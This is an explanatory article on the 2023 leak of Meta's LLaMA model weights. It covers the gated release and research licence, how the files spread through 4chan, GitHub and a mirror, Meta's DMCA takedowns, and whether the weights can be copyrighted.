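# The March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and the Senate letter that followed

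## LLaMA and the researchers it was meant for

LLaMA is a family of large language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the models to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the imageboard 4chan, which let anyone get the files without applying. A few days later, Fortune (2023) quoted the magazine Vice's description of the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this only partly worked. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks of the release. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence.

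### Weights, base models and chatbots

A language model predicts the next token in a text (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The computer adds the predicted token to the text and repeats the procedure. Each prediction is the result of a very long calculation, and the model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers used in that calculation. They start out random, and during training a computer repeatedly adjusts them so that the predictions come closer to the real next token in a huge collection of text.

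The program that performs the calculation is short by comparison, and developers often publish it. Nearly all the money spent on training goes into producing the weights. Anyone with the weights, the program and a suitable computer can run the model offline, without an account or the developer's knowledge. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller data set to change how it behaves.

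LLaMA was a base model, trained only to continue text. A base model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations on the web. In one sample, Meta's researchers supplied the opening of a recommendation letter for a dragon feeder at the "Magic Unicorn Corporation", and the largest LLaMA model wrote the rest. A chatbot such as ChatGPT also starts as a base model, but its developer then fine-tunes it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, commonly by having people rate its answers. Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card*, a summary of the model's properties and intended uses, warned that LLaMA had not been trained on human feedback and could therefore produce toxic, false or unhelpful text. It advised users not to build applications on LLaMA without first assessing and reducing the risks.

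LLaMA had no trained-in refusals for anyone to remove. It was also less convenient than a chatbot, though not by much. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, describes a single, brief experiment in fine-tuning the largest one on instructions. That model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%, and it became better at following instructions.

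### What a developer controls after release

With API access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send text to the model over the internet. The developer can log or block any request, close a user's account, and fix a problem for every user at once. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a paper from the same month as LLaMA, ranked six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman, who worked at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, judged that an API lets outsiders do research while the developer can still track what they do. However, the developer decides what outsiders may examine, and some research on how models work internally requires the weights.

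Anyone may download open weights, usually under a licence with conditions. By releasing them, the developer gives up nearly all control over how the model is used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that the developer can no longer observe what people do with the model or trace a particular misuse to its source. Users can fine-tune safeguards away, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The developer of a closed model can still open it later, but an open release can't be reversed. Websites can delete their copies, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Deletion does little to stop a motivated person, who can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

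Meta chose gated release, in which the developer gives the weights only to applicants it approves, on terms it sets. Once a recipient has the file, though, the developer has no more technical control over that copy than it would over a copy of an open model. Solaiman called the gating of downloadable systems "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot see whether one of them passes the weights on, but still thought it had some value as a barrier to sharing. Gating had already failed in 2022, when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, began offering access to a version on its own servers.

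A single leak is enough to make the weights public, so the risk depends heavily on how many people receive them. Suppose a developer approves 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Careful vetting lowers the chance that each person leaks the file, but a programme meant to reach researchers around the world increases the number of recipients.

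### The models

LLaMA came in four sizes, which Meta named by their approximate number of parameters in billions. The table gives the figures Touvron and colleagues reported, plus the memory the weights alone take up at two bytes per parameter, a common format at the time.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Processor-hours to train | Memory for weights | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
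| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 82,432 | about 13 GB | 35.1% |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 135,168 | about 26 GB | 46.9% |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 | about 65 GB | 57.8% |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 | about 130 GB | 63.4% |

The training text came entirely from publicly available sources. Two-thirds of it was English web pages from the Common Crawl archive, and the rest included other web text, computer code, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Touvron and colleagues stressed that the sources were public because many rival models relied on private or undocumented data, whereas they considered their own model compatible with open-sourcing.

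What set the smaller models apart was how long Meta trained them. Earlier work by Hoffmann and colleagues had asked how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and its recommendation for a model of 10 billion parameters was about 200 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Touvron and colleagues objected that this ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. If many people are going to use a model, it can pay to take a smaller one and train it well past the point that looks efficient during training, because each later use is cheaper. The 7B model received about 150 tokens per parameter, and it was still improving after a trillion tokens. (The 65B model, at about 21 per parameter, stayed close to the older recipe.)

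In the best-known result, Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13B model outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than ten times as many. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which the paper gives both scores. Some margins were large (78.1% against 60.5% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ) and others tiny (79.2% against 78.9% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test). It also led on MMLU, 46.9% to 43.9%. The 65B model was competitive with DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, which the paper described as the best models then available, although it trailed both on MMLU.

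The researchers took the rival models' scores in these comparisons from the rivals' own papers, and the GPT-3 they used was the original 2020 model. OpenAI had improved on it by early 2023, and the LLaMA paper itself lists a later OpenAI model at 77.4% on MMLU, well above even the fine-tuned LLaMA. Meta had shown that a much smaller model could match the original GPT-3, but it had not matched the best model OpenAI was then selling.

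The claim about the 13B model mattered most for who could run LLaMA. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 would need about 350 GB of memory, which means a rack of specialised processors. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the 13B model ran on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor that Nvidia launched in 2017, and that they expected this to "help democratize the access and study" of language models. Meta's own code required a little more hardware. The instructions in its *LLaMA* repository kept only the 7B model whole and split the 13B model into two parts and the 65B model into eight, normally with one processor for each part.

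Solaiman had written that ordinary consumer hardware was unlikely to support large and powerful models, and had treated the need for infrastructure as a separate barrier to access. LLaMA lowered that barrier considerably. Training the 65B model took about three weeks on 2,048 processors, which very few organisations could afford, but anyone who obtained the finished weights could use the model without training it.

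Current models far outperform LLaMA. The 65B model solved 10.6% of a set of middle-school and high-school mathematics problems. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions.

### Why Meta shared the weights, and with whom

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), its announcement of 24 February, Meta AI said it was sharing the models to help researchers. It argued that few of them had full access to large models because training and running them took so many resources. This limited their understanding of how such models work and held back efforts to reduce bias, toxicity and false statements. Smaller models would let people without much infrastructure test new approaches. Touvron and colleagues gave the same reasons and added an environmental one, that others would not have to repeat the training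 on which Meta had already spent the energy.

Meta had less at stake commercially than it might have. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) at the launch that the company was not using LLaMA in its products. Zuckerberg wrote the same day that Meta was "committed to this open model of research".

The announcement described Meta as "publicly releasing" LLaMA, which was true of the paper and the code but not of the weights. For those, Meta would decide case by case. Three groups could apply:

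- academic researchers
- people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia
- industry research laboratories anywhere in the world

Applicants filled in an online form, and those Meta approved received download links by email. Meta said it restricted access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but did not specify what kind of misuse. The LLaMA paper did include tests for bias and toxicity.

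### What the licence allowed

Meta licensed LLaMA's code under the GNU General Public License, version 3 (GPLv3), but licensed the weights for research only. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey, also records this split. GPLv3 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program, even commercially, as long as they pass on modified versions under the same licence. The code was of little use for generating text without trained weights, so the research-only terms were the ones that mattered in practice.

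Those terms are in Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*. It granted each licensee a personal, revocable right to copy, distribute and adapt the material "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It then ruled out a series of uses:

- any commercial or production purpose
- military purposes, or work in the service of nuclear technology
- surveillance, including research on surveillance
- biometric processing, such as face recognition
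- anything that broke the law, infringed other people's rights or violated export controls and sanctions

The same limits applied to modified versions and to "any data produced by the Software", so a company could not use LLaMA's output in a commercial product even if it never shipped the model itself. Licensees also promised not to bypass any security measure or usage restriction that Meta had built in.

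The licence barred licensees from transferring or sublicensing their rights without Meta's written consent. But the grant included the word "distribute", and another clause required any copy to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Together, the clauses seem to allow licensees to share the weights to some extent in the course of their own non-commercial research, though a public upload open to anyone is hard to fit within that purpose.

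The licence was hard to enforce. It ended automatically if a licensee broke it, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice. A former licensee lost the legal right to use the model but still had the file, and the agreement did not require them to delete it. Meta could sue an offender only after identifying them, and the developer cannot see what happens to a model after an ordinary download.

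### Timeline, February to July 2023

- 24 February: Meta announces LLaMA, publishes the paper and the code, and invites researchers to apply for the weights.
- 3 March: Someone posts a link to the weights on 4chan; CyberScoop reported that it spread quickly and that several torrents soon carried the model. (In a torrent, downloaders also pass pieces of the file to one another, so no single host can stop the sharing.)
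- 6 March: Meta asks Hugging Face to take down copies of the weights, and Hugging Face complies.
- 20 March: Meta sends the code-hosting site GitHub a DMCA notice, a request under US copyright law to remove material said to infringe. Its target is a script that downloads the weights from another site.
- 21 March: GitHub takes the script down.
- 16 May: A Senate Judiciary subcommittee holds a hearing on rules for AI, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the witnesses. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chairs it, and Josh Hawley is its senior Republican.
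- 6 June: Blumenthal and Hawley write to Zuckerberg about the leak.
- 15 June: The senators' deadline for Meta's answers.
- 18 July: Meta makes Llama 2 available free of charge for "research and commercial use", as Fortune (2023) reported that day.

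## How access was controlled and how the weights got out

### From application to download

Once Meta approved an application, it emailed the researcher a download link. Under the instructions that Touvron and colleagues published with the code, the researcher then pasted the link into a short script called download.sh. Running the script fetched the weights and the tokenizer, a file that defines how the model splits text into tokens.

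The link was a signed URL, a web address that includes a code generated with the file owner's secret key. The server checks the code before it sends the file, but ordinarily does not check who is requesting it, so the link works for anyone who has it until it expires or the owner cancels it. Meta vetted the person who received the email but had no check that the same person was using the link.

It is unclear how strictly Meta vetted applicants. According to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished in May 2023, applicants gave Meta an email address and downloaded the model once the company had vetted them. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* cited numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without asking much. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, said he had downloaded the model legitimately, and according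 to the article *Runaway LLaMA*, he turned the 13B version into a Discord chatbot. These statements are weak evidence because nobody outside Meta could check them, but they fit a light review better than a strict one. Meta also worked fast, since the leaker had a working link about a week after applications opened on 24 February.

After the download, only the licence restrained the recipient. The package contained ordinary files that anyone could copy, with no password or activation step.

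### The 4chan post and the pull request

The leak began in a long-running thread on 4chan's technology board, where users tried out chatbots, mainly for role-play. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* (2023) reported that a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights there.

Accounts differ on the date of the post. Analytics India Magazine put it at around 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, 2 March, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* (2023) and The Verge dated it to Friday, 3 March. Time zones do not explain the difference, because 9:45 p.m. in India was 11:15 a.m. the same day in New York. The Indian report is more precise about the time but gets other details wrong. It gives Common Crawl's share of the training data as 60.7%, where Meta's paper gives 67%, and it says the smallest LLaMA model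 beat GPT-3, which Meta had claimed for the 13B model. Friday therefore has better support, though the post may have gone up on Thursday and been noticed by few people outside 4chan until the next day.

On Friday 3 March, the torrent link also appeared on Meta's own GitHub page. A user opened a pull request in the LLaMA repository titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", which proposed adding the link to the instructions, alongside the link to Meta's application form. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request to propose a change to a public project, and other people can read it while the project's owners decide whether to accept it. Analytics India Magazine took the proposal as a dig at the application process.

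Whether or not the pull request was a joke, it gave people a convenient place to find the weights, even without Meta accepting it. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers, at one point referred readers to the pull request if they needed "to obtain access to the model data". They later changed the passage in *Update README.md (#444)* to say in bold that people should request the models from Facebook.

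A second pull request, on 4 March, linked to copies that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, the site where many researchers already went for models, so people no longer needed torrent software. Two days later, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies. Analytics India Magazine, however, described the second link as another torrent, with an alternative set of weights.

### Presser's shortcut

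Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, gave the most detailed account of how the weights spread. He had assembled Books3, a collection of books that Meta used to train LLaMA. The Verge interviewed him on 6 March, and he posted the transcript under his username, shawwn (2023).

Presser heard about LLaMA, started the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. He did not want to wait, so he looked through the files that had already downloaded. One of them contained a working link to Meta's server. That file was probably the leaker's copy of download.sh, because Presser elsewhere called it a script, and recipients who followed Meta's instructions had pasted their link into a script like that. The leaker seems to have shared the whole folder without removing the link.

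Meta's server sent Presser data at 220 MB per second. The four models have about 117 billion parameters in total (6.7 + 13.0 + 32.5 + 65.2 = 117.4), which take up about 235 GB at two bytes each. Downloading that much at 220 MB per second takes about 18 minutes. Presser recorded similar figures in *llama-dl*, the GitHub repository where he published a script for using the link under the name shawwn. He listed files totalling 235,164,838,073 bytes and timed the complete download at 19 minutes and 21 seconds.

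His figures for the torrent are less consistent. A sixteen-hour download would average about 4 MB per second, but in the repository he gave the torrent's speed on 4 March as 11 MB per second, which would take about six hours. Both could be right, since a torrent usually speeds up as more people finish downloading and share their copies.

Presser announced the link on Twitter, and it stopped working within two hours. He believed Meta had shut it off, and he was probably right, although a preset limit on time or downloads would have looked the same from outside. He noted the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time but didn't record the date. His other notes are consistent with either 4 or 5 March.

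He then made a mirror, a copy on another server. The main obstacle was cost, because most storage companies charge for each gigabyte that people download. At ten cents per gigabyte, a thousand complete downloads of LLaMA would cost about $23,500. Presser used Cloudflare's storage service, R2, which has no such charge. He said in the interview that he had the mirror running 90 minutes after he started work, and his notes record it as ready at 3:58 a.m., 75 minutes after the note about the closure. The mirror was slower than Meta's server but much faster than the torrent. In a later version of the notes, he timed a full download at 98 minutes, or about 40 MB per second.

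By 6 March the announcement had more than 140,000 views. Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models. GitHub took the repository down later that month at Meta's request.

Presser openly explained that he thought individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He allowed that this might become dangerous within the next ten years, but did not think it was dangerous yet. He conceded that knowingly using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal, but doubted that Meta would pursue anyone for it, because the company advertised LLaMA as open source and would lose standing among machine-learning researchers. He also argued that his own views were mostly irrelevant, since the torrent was not going away and determined hackers could get the weights anyway.

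That last argument is probably right about determined hackers but less convincing about everyone else. Presser himself had looked for a shortcut because he found the torrent too slow, and some people who would not have bothered with the torrent presumably ran a single command that finished in under two hours.

### Checking that the files were genuine

The upload to 4chan was anonymous, so the files could have been fake or tampered with. James Vincent reported in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* on 8 March 2023 that several AI researchers had downloaded them and considered them legitimate. One of them, the machine-learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed officially and confirmed that they matched.

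A test that Presser ran supports this. A torrent includes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of its data, and torrent software uses it to check files before sharing them. Presser downloaded the models with his script and then opened the torrent in the same folder. The software began sharing at once, which meant it had verified his files as identical to the torrent's. He appears to have run the test while the script still used Meta's link, in which case the torrent held exactly what Meta's server was sending out.

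The test also helps show which models leaked. Presser's file list includes all four sizes, with the 33B model labelled 30B, although Analytics India Magazine mentioned only the 7B and 65B models. Several torrents were soon circulating, so an earlier one may have held only those two. But Presser described his as the original torrent, and his list is much better evidence than a passing line in a news report. All four models were public by 4 March at the latest.

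### Meta's first statements

Meta neither confirmed the leak outright nor denied it. A spokesperson sent a statement to Joseph Cox, who quoted it in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* on 7 March. The company said it had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier language models, and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It still believed its release strategy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". CyberScoop received the same wording, and The Verge attributed part of it to Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI.

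The word "tried" understated what had happened, since anyone could now download the model. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the leaked files were authentic or where they had come from. But in one of its takedown requests, quoted by Vice, Meta complained of "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", which suggests the files were Meta's.

### Who leaked the weights

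Neither Meta nor the reporters who covered the leak named the person behind "llamanon", and no one appears to have publicly identified them since. Some people speculated that a Meta employee was responsible. Presser thought the leaker was an approved outsider, because the link looked like one that Meta had sent to an applicant.

Presser also thought Meta could identify the leaker. He said the company had "probably" generated a separate link for each recipient and kept a list, so it only needed to look up the link in the torrent. He was inferring this and had not seen Meta's system. Analytics India Magazine reported, without giving a source, that the leaker had left in a unique identifier that Meta had added specifically to catch leakers.

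The identifier was most likely the link. If Meta had hidden a different mark in each recipient's weights, Di Ferrante's official copy should have differed slightly from the leaked one, but he found that they matched. This assumes that his comparison was exact and that he was not using the leaker's own download. Even a traceable link would only have led Meta to an approved account. A colleague might have used that account, or the recipient might have passed the files to a friend who posted them.

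### What Meta could have done instead

After the leak, Meta's approval process mainly held back people who followed the rules. Chris Meserole, who directed an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to strike a balance and was now "in the worst place of all," with the model still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* similarly argued that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors used the leaked copy.

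Some precautions would have barely hindered research. When Meta released Llama 2, it made the download links expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads, according to the instructions published with the code. A similar limit on the LLaMA links might have stopped Presser from using the leaker's link. It would not have prevented the torrent, because the leaker already had the files by then.

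Meta could have limited the first release to a few dozen laboratories that it knew well. This would have made a leak less likely, but it would also have shut out many of the people LLaMA was meant for, researchers without connections to a large AI company. As a compromise, Meta could have released the four model sizes in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. If Meta had sent out the 7B model first, that model might still have leaked, but the 65B model would not have leaked with it. Staging would have delayed anyone studying how behaviour changes with size, or whose work needed the strongest model.

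Meta could have marked each recipient's copy with a different set of changes to a secret selection of the weights, too small to affect how the model performed. If a copy leaked, the company could have compared it with the original to work out whose it was. This would have caused researchers little inconvenience, although their files would no longer have been identical, which makes it harder to reproduce one another's results exactly.

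But a mark does not stop anyone from copying a file. It deters leaks only if recipients know about it and expect Meta to act, and the files stay public even if Meta finds the leaker. Fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights can also damage a mark, and two recipients could compare their copies to see where they differ. The LLaMA leak gives some reason to doubt that marks would deter leaks. If Presser was right about the link, the leaker was already traceable and either did not notice or did not care.

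If Meta had kept the weights on its own servers and offered access only through an API, no approved researcher could have leaked them, although an employee or an intruder still might have. The Decoder noted that OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT only this way, which also let OpenAI filter violent or sexual content.

An API would have been enough for some of the research Meta wanted. To measure how often a model produces toxic or false text, a researcher only needs to send it prompts and read the results. Finding out why it does so usually means looking at the calculations inside the model, and testing a remedy often means retraining it. Meta (2023) had said it wanted to support this kind of research by sharing LLaMA. With an API, researchers would also have depended on Meta to keep the same version of the model available. Making the models small would have been much less useful, since Meta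 would have been running them.

In a **hosted sandbox**, researchers would have run their own programs on Meta's computers. The programs could have read and changed the weights, but Meta would have blocked them from copying the files out. This would have allowed most work on the model's internals, including fine-tuning, and it comes closest to what Meta said it wanted without giving anyone the weights.

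However, it would have been expensive for Meta. If 500 researchers had each used the 65B model for 100 hours on eight processors, the number in Meta's standard setup, that would have taken 400,000 processor-hours, about two-fifths of what it took to train the model. At the rental price of about $2 an hour that Presser quoted for a suitable processor, this would have cost about $800,000. Meta could afford that much, but it would probably have rationed the time and had to decide whose experiments deserved it. With downloadable weights, researchers find their own computers and need no permission for each project.

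Weights could also leak from a sandbox, because researchers have to take their results out and a dishonest one could disguise pieces of the weights as results. Meta could have limited how much data each person took out. At 1 GB a day, removing the 65B model's 130 GB would take more than four months, but removing the 7B model's 13 GB would take only about two weeks. A tighter limit would protect the weights better but hinder honest researchers who need to export large data sets, such as records of the model's internal activity.

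Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, favoured applying control later, on social networks such as Facebook. He told the New York Times that you can't prevent people from creating nonsense or dangerous information, but you can stop it from spreading. This may work for propaganda, which needs a large audience. It offers less protection against a fraudster who messages each victim privately, or against someone who wants dangerous instructions for their own use.

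Sharing weights with researchers depends partly on trust. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak was likely to damage trust between companies like Meta and the academics they share their work with. If people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology within legal and ethical limits, she said, relations would become more adversarial and it would be "harder for people to release things". Biderman was not arguing for secrecy, as her own laboratory had published open models. People who downloaded the leaked copy got the weights a few days early or without filling in a form, but the leak could hurt researchers who had kept to the terms and would need a company's cooperation the next time. Meta said that it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over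 open or closed A.I. research* (2023).

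## Removing copies after the leak

Meta asked the websites where people were sharing the files to remove them, since it could not delete copies from strangers' computers. It relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that lets a copyright owner get material removed from a website quickly without a court order.

### How notice and takedown works

A website that hosts users' uploads could in principle owe damages for the infringing ones. A single claim can cost up to $150,000, according to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. The DMCA shields the website from this liability if it follows a set procedure:

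1. The copyright owner, or an agent, sends the website a notice that identifies the work and the material said to infringe it.
2. The website removes the material and passes the notice to the user who posted it.
3. The user may send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
4. The website forwards the counter-notice to the owner and waits 10 to 14 days (the statute counts business days).
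5. If the owner has not sued by then, the website restores the material.

GitHub tells its users that it does little more than check whether each notice meets the legal requirements. Because the website doesn't decide who is right, a takedown is poor evidence that the claimant owned a copyright. A restoration is equally poor evidence that the user was in the right, since the claimant may have thought a lawsuit wasn't worth the trouble.

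To send a counter-notice, users must give their name and address, which the claimant may see, and accept in advance that a US federal court can hear any resulting lawsuit. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* warns that "you might get sued".

### The requests to Hugging Face and GitHub

The copies on Hugging Face were the simpler case because users had uploaded the weights themselves. Meta asked for their removal on 6 March, two days after the second pull request pointed people to them. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared a staff notice about the request and warned users against uploading the weights.

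Meta took another two weeks to act against llama-dl, Presser's repository on GitHub. On 20 March, OpSec Online sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). Its wording is so close to the passage in Hugging Face's staff notice that Meta probably used one template for both. The template seems to have come from the film or television business, since it contains a complaint about "downloading and/or streaming" and forbids anyone to "exhibit" Meta's property without permission.

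OpSec identified that property only as LLaMA and gave the URL of Meta's announcement. It did not say whether Meta was claiming copyright in the weights, the code or both. The distinction matters because Meta had released the code under GPLv3, which allows anyone to redistribute it.

By then, hundreds of GitHub users had forked llama-dl, copying it into their own accounts. GitHub normally leaves forks up when it disables the original, because their owners may have changed them or may have a right to use the material. It makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the claimant states, after reviewing a "representative number", that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the original. OpSec included that statement in GitHub's prescribed wording, without saying how many forks it had reviewed. The next day, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of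 403 repositories.

Presser probably got no chance to edit the repository first. GitHub usually gives a user about one business day to remove the offending part, but it skips this step when a claimant objects to a repository as a whole, as OpSec did.

### A script without the weights

None of this affected Meta's files, because llama-dl contained a download script and the weights were on Presser's mirror at Cloudflare. Anyone who had saved the script could keep using it as long as the mirror stayed up.

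The difference also changes the legal claim. A person who uploads the weights is copying them, which directly infringes Meta's copyright if Meta has one. Presser's script contained instructions for downloading the files. OpSec covered both situations by accusing GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating" downloads, and the "facilitating" claim has some basis in law. GitHub tells users that distributing software can be infringement if they induce other people to infringe with it.

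To win on that basis, Meta would have had to prove that people infringed its copyright by running the script and that Presser had encouraged them to. Encouragement would have been easy to prove, since he had advertised the script on Twitter as a way to get LLaMA. Most of the people who ran it had no permission from Meta, although an approved researcher who wanted a faster download arguably did. Meta's case was less direct because the weights themselves were not on GitHub, but it still depended on whether a model's weights can be copyrighted, which would have been hard to establish.

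Meta might also have argued that the script violated the DMCA's separate ban on bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works, because the script's first version used the leaker's private link to Meta's server. But an ordinary infringement notice was much faster. GitHub has lawyers and engineers review claims about bypassing barriers, contacts the repository's owner first, and leaves the material up if it is unsure.

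### The counter-notice

A draft counter-notice dated 31 March 2023 is still online, with blanks for the sender's name, address, telephone number and email address. The text of Meta's notice appears above it, along with an instruction to draft a reply arguing that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable. This looks like a chatbot prompt and its answer, so a language model almost certainly wrote the draft. GitHub requires contact details and a signature, so it could not have accepted the draft in that form.

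According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarised a Business Insider report by Kali Hays, the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright, GitHub restored the material, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) similarly says that Meta "eventually gave up" as the model spread and people began contesting its requests. The paper's footnote for this claim cites only Meta's original notice, which cannot show what happened afterwards.

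The two accounts agree, so llama-dl probably came back and Meta probably never sued over it. Neither quotes the counter-notice, so it is unclear whether the user completed the draft or wrote something else. If the user sent it on 31 March, Meta would have had until about 20 April to sue. The owners of the 402 forks may have had to file their own counter-notices.

The draft makes four arguments against copyright in the weights, of very uneven quality.

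It begins with the training data, which it describes as publicly available and mostly in the public domain. But most text that is publicly available online is still under copyright and so not in the public domain, and LLaMA's training data included the books in Books3. A new work can also have its own copyright even if it draws entirely on public-domain material, as a new translation of Homer does.

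A better argument is that Meta can't base its ownership of the weights on text it doesn't own. A collection of other people's material can have its own copyright only if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automated scraping and filtering meets this standard. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, a 2024 paper, considers whether weights are a compressed copy of the training text, but that theory would mainly give rights to the people who wrote the text. In November 2023, a judge hearing several authors' lawsuit against Meta rejected a related theory, writing that it was "nonsensical" to regard the LLaMA models themselves as adaptations of the authors' books (quoted on the blog of software developer Willison, 2023).

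The draft's next argument is that a model learns facts and ideas, which copyright does not cover. This argument is incomplete, because an encyclopaedia also consists of facts and copyright protects its wording. Meta later gave it some support, however. Defending itself against the authors in September 2023, Meta described training as extracting a "vast, complex set of statistical correlations" about the order of tokens, and added that copyright does not protect facts (Complete Music Update, 2023). Meta was describing what it had taken from the books and conceded nothing about its own rights. Still, if the weights record statistical facts about other people's writing, it is hard to say which part of them is Meta's expression.

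The draft then appeals to merger, the rule that copyright does not protect an expression if there are only one or a few ways to express the idea. This is probably its weakest argument. Training starts from random numbers, so if Meta had trained LLaMA again from a different starting point, it would have got different weights that worked about equally well. There are a vast number of ways to write down a model like LLaMA. (That doesn't make Meta an author, since the variation comes from chance.)

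The last argument is the best of the four. US copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and the weights are numbers a computer uses in a calculation. But ordinary software is functional too, and a federal appeals court held in 1983 that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't readily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights.

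### Whether anyone owns the weights

That answer suggests an argument the draft barely mentioned, based on the rule that US copyright requires a human author. On 16 March 2023, four days before OpSec's notice, the US Copyright Office published guidance that it would not register works a machine produces automatically without creative input from a person. The guidance was about AI-generated text and images, and in it the Office compared a user's prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist.

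Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training too. Meta's researchers chose the data and the method, but the training process set the 65 billion numbers in the largest model.

The case for authorship rests on the choices Meta's researchers did make. A photographer does not place every dot in a picture either, but the US Supreme Court held in 1884 that a photograph could be copyrighted because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* leaves open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters is enough. A photographer, however, can roughly foresee the picture those choices will produce, while nobody at Meta could have predicted any particular weight. The researchers had a better idea of how the model would behave, but behaviour is closer to function, which copyright does not protect.

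Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide whose US chapter is by the law firm Sidley Austin, says that model weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright and that, as of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in them. It says patents probably wouldn't help either, because bare numbers are not patentable.

This makes Meta's apparent decision not to sue easy to understand. The owner of a US work generally has to register it before suing for infringement. Meta would therefore have had to present the weights to the Copyright Office as a work of human authorship, just after the Office had published its guidance. Losing in court could then have weakened its claim to every later model. By sending notices, Meta could get websites to act without testing the claim.

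Plagiarism Today reported that many people, including Franklin Graves at IP Watchdog, saw irony in Meta training LLaMA on copyrighted works without permission and then using copyright to protect the model. Meta has defended such training as fair use. According to Chambers, a court ruled in Meta's favour in June 2025 on the evidence in one case, *Kadrey v. Meta*.

#### Trade secrets

Chambers names trade secret law and contract as the main protections for weights. A trade secret must be valuable because it is not generally known, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights on a company's own servers can meet both conditions. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Developing and protecting AI systems* likewise suggests that trade secret protection may work particularly well if outsiders see only a system's output.

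LLaMA was a poor fit for trade secret law. Meta sent the files to outside researchers without a password, under a licence that mentioned a right to distribute them. It could have argued that its approval process and the limits in the licence were reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, and it might have had a claim against the leaker. Trade secret law can also apply to a stranger who knows that someone obtained the secret improperly, which contract law usually can't. But a trade secret claim gets weaker as the secret spreads, and within days anyone with torrent software could download the weights.

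#### Contract

The licence was a contract between Meta and each researcher who accepted it. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." If a researcher passed the files to a friend who posted a torrent, Meta could sue the researcher for breaking the agreement, but a student who downloaded the torrent had agreed to nothing.

Open-source licences bind people who never signed anything because copying a copyrighted program without permission is infringement. Anyone who wants to copy the program therefore needs the licence and has to accept its conditions. If copyright does not cover the weights, the student needs no permission from Meta and can ignore the licence, even if it came with the files.

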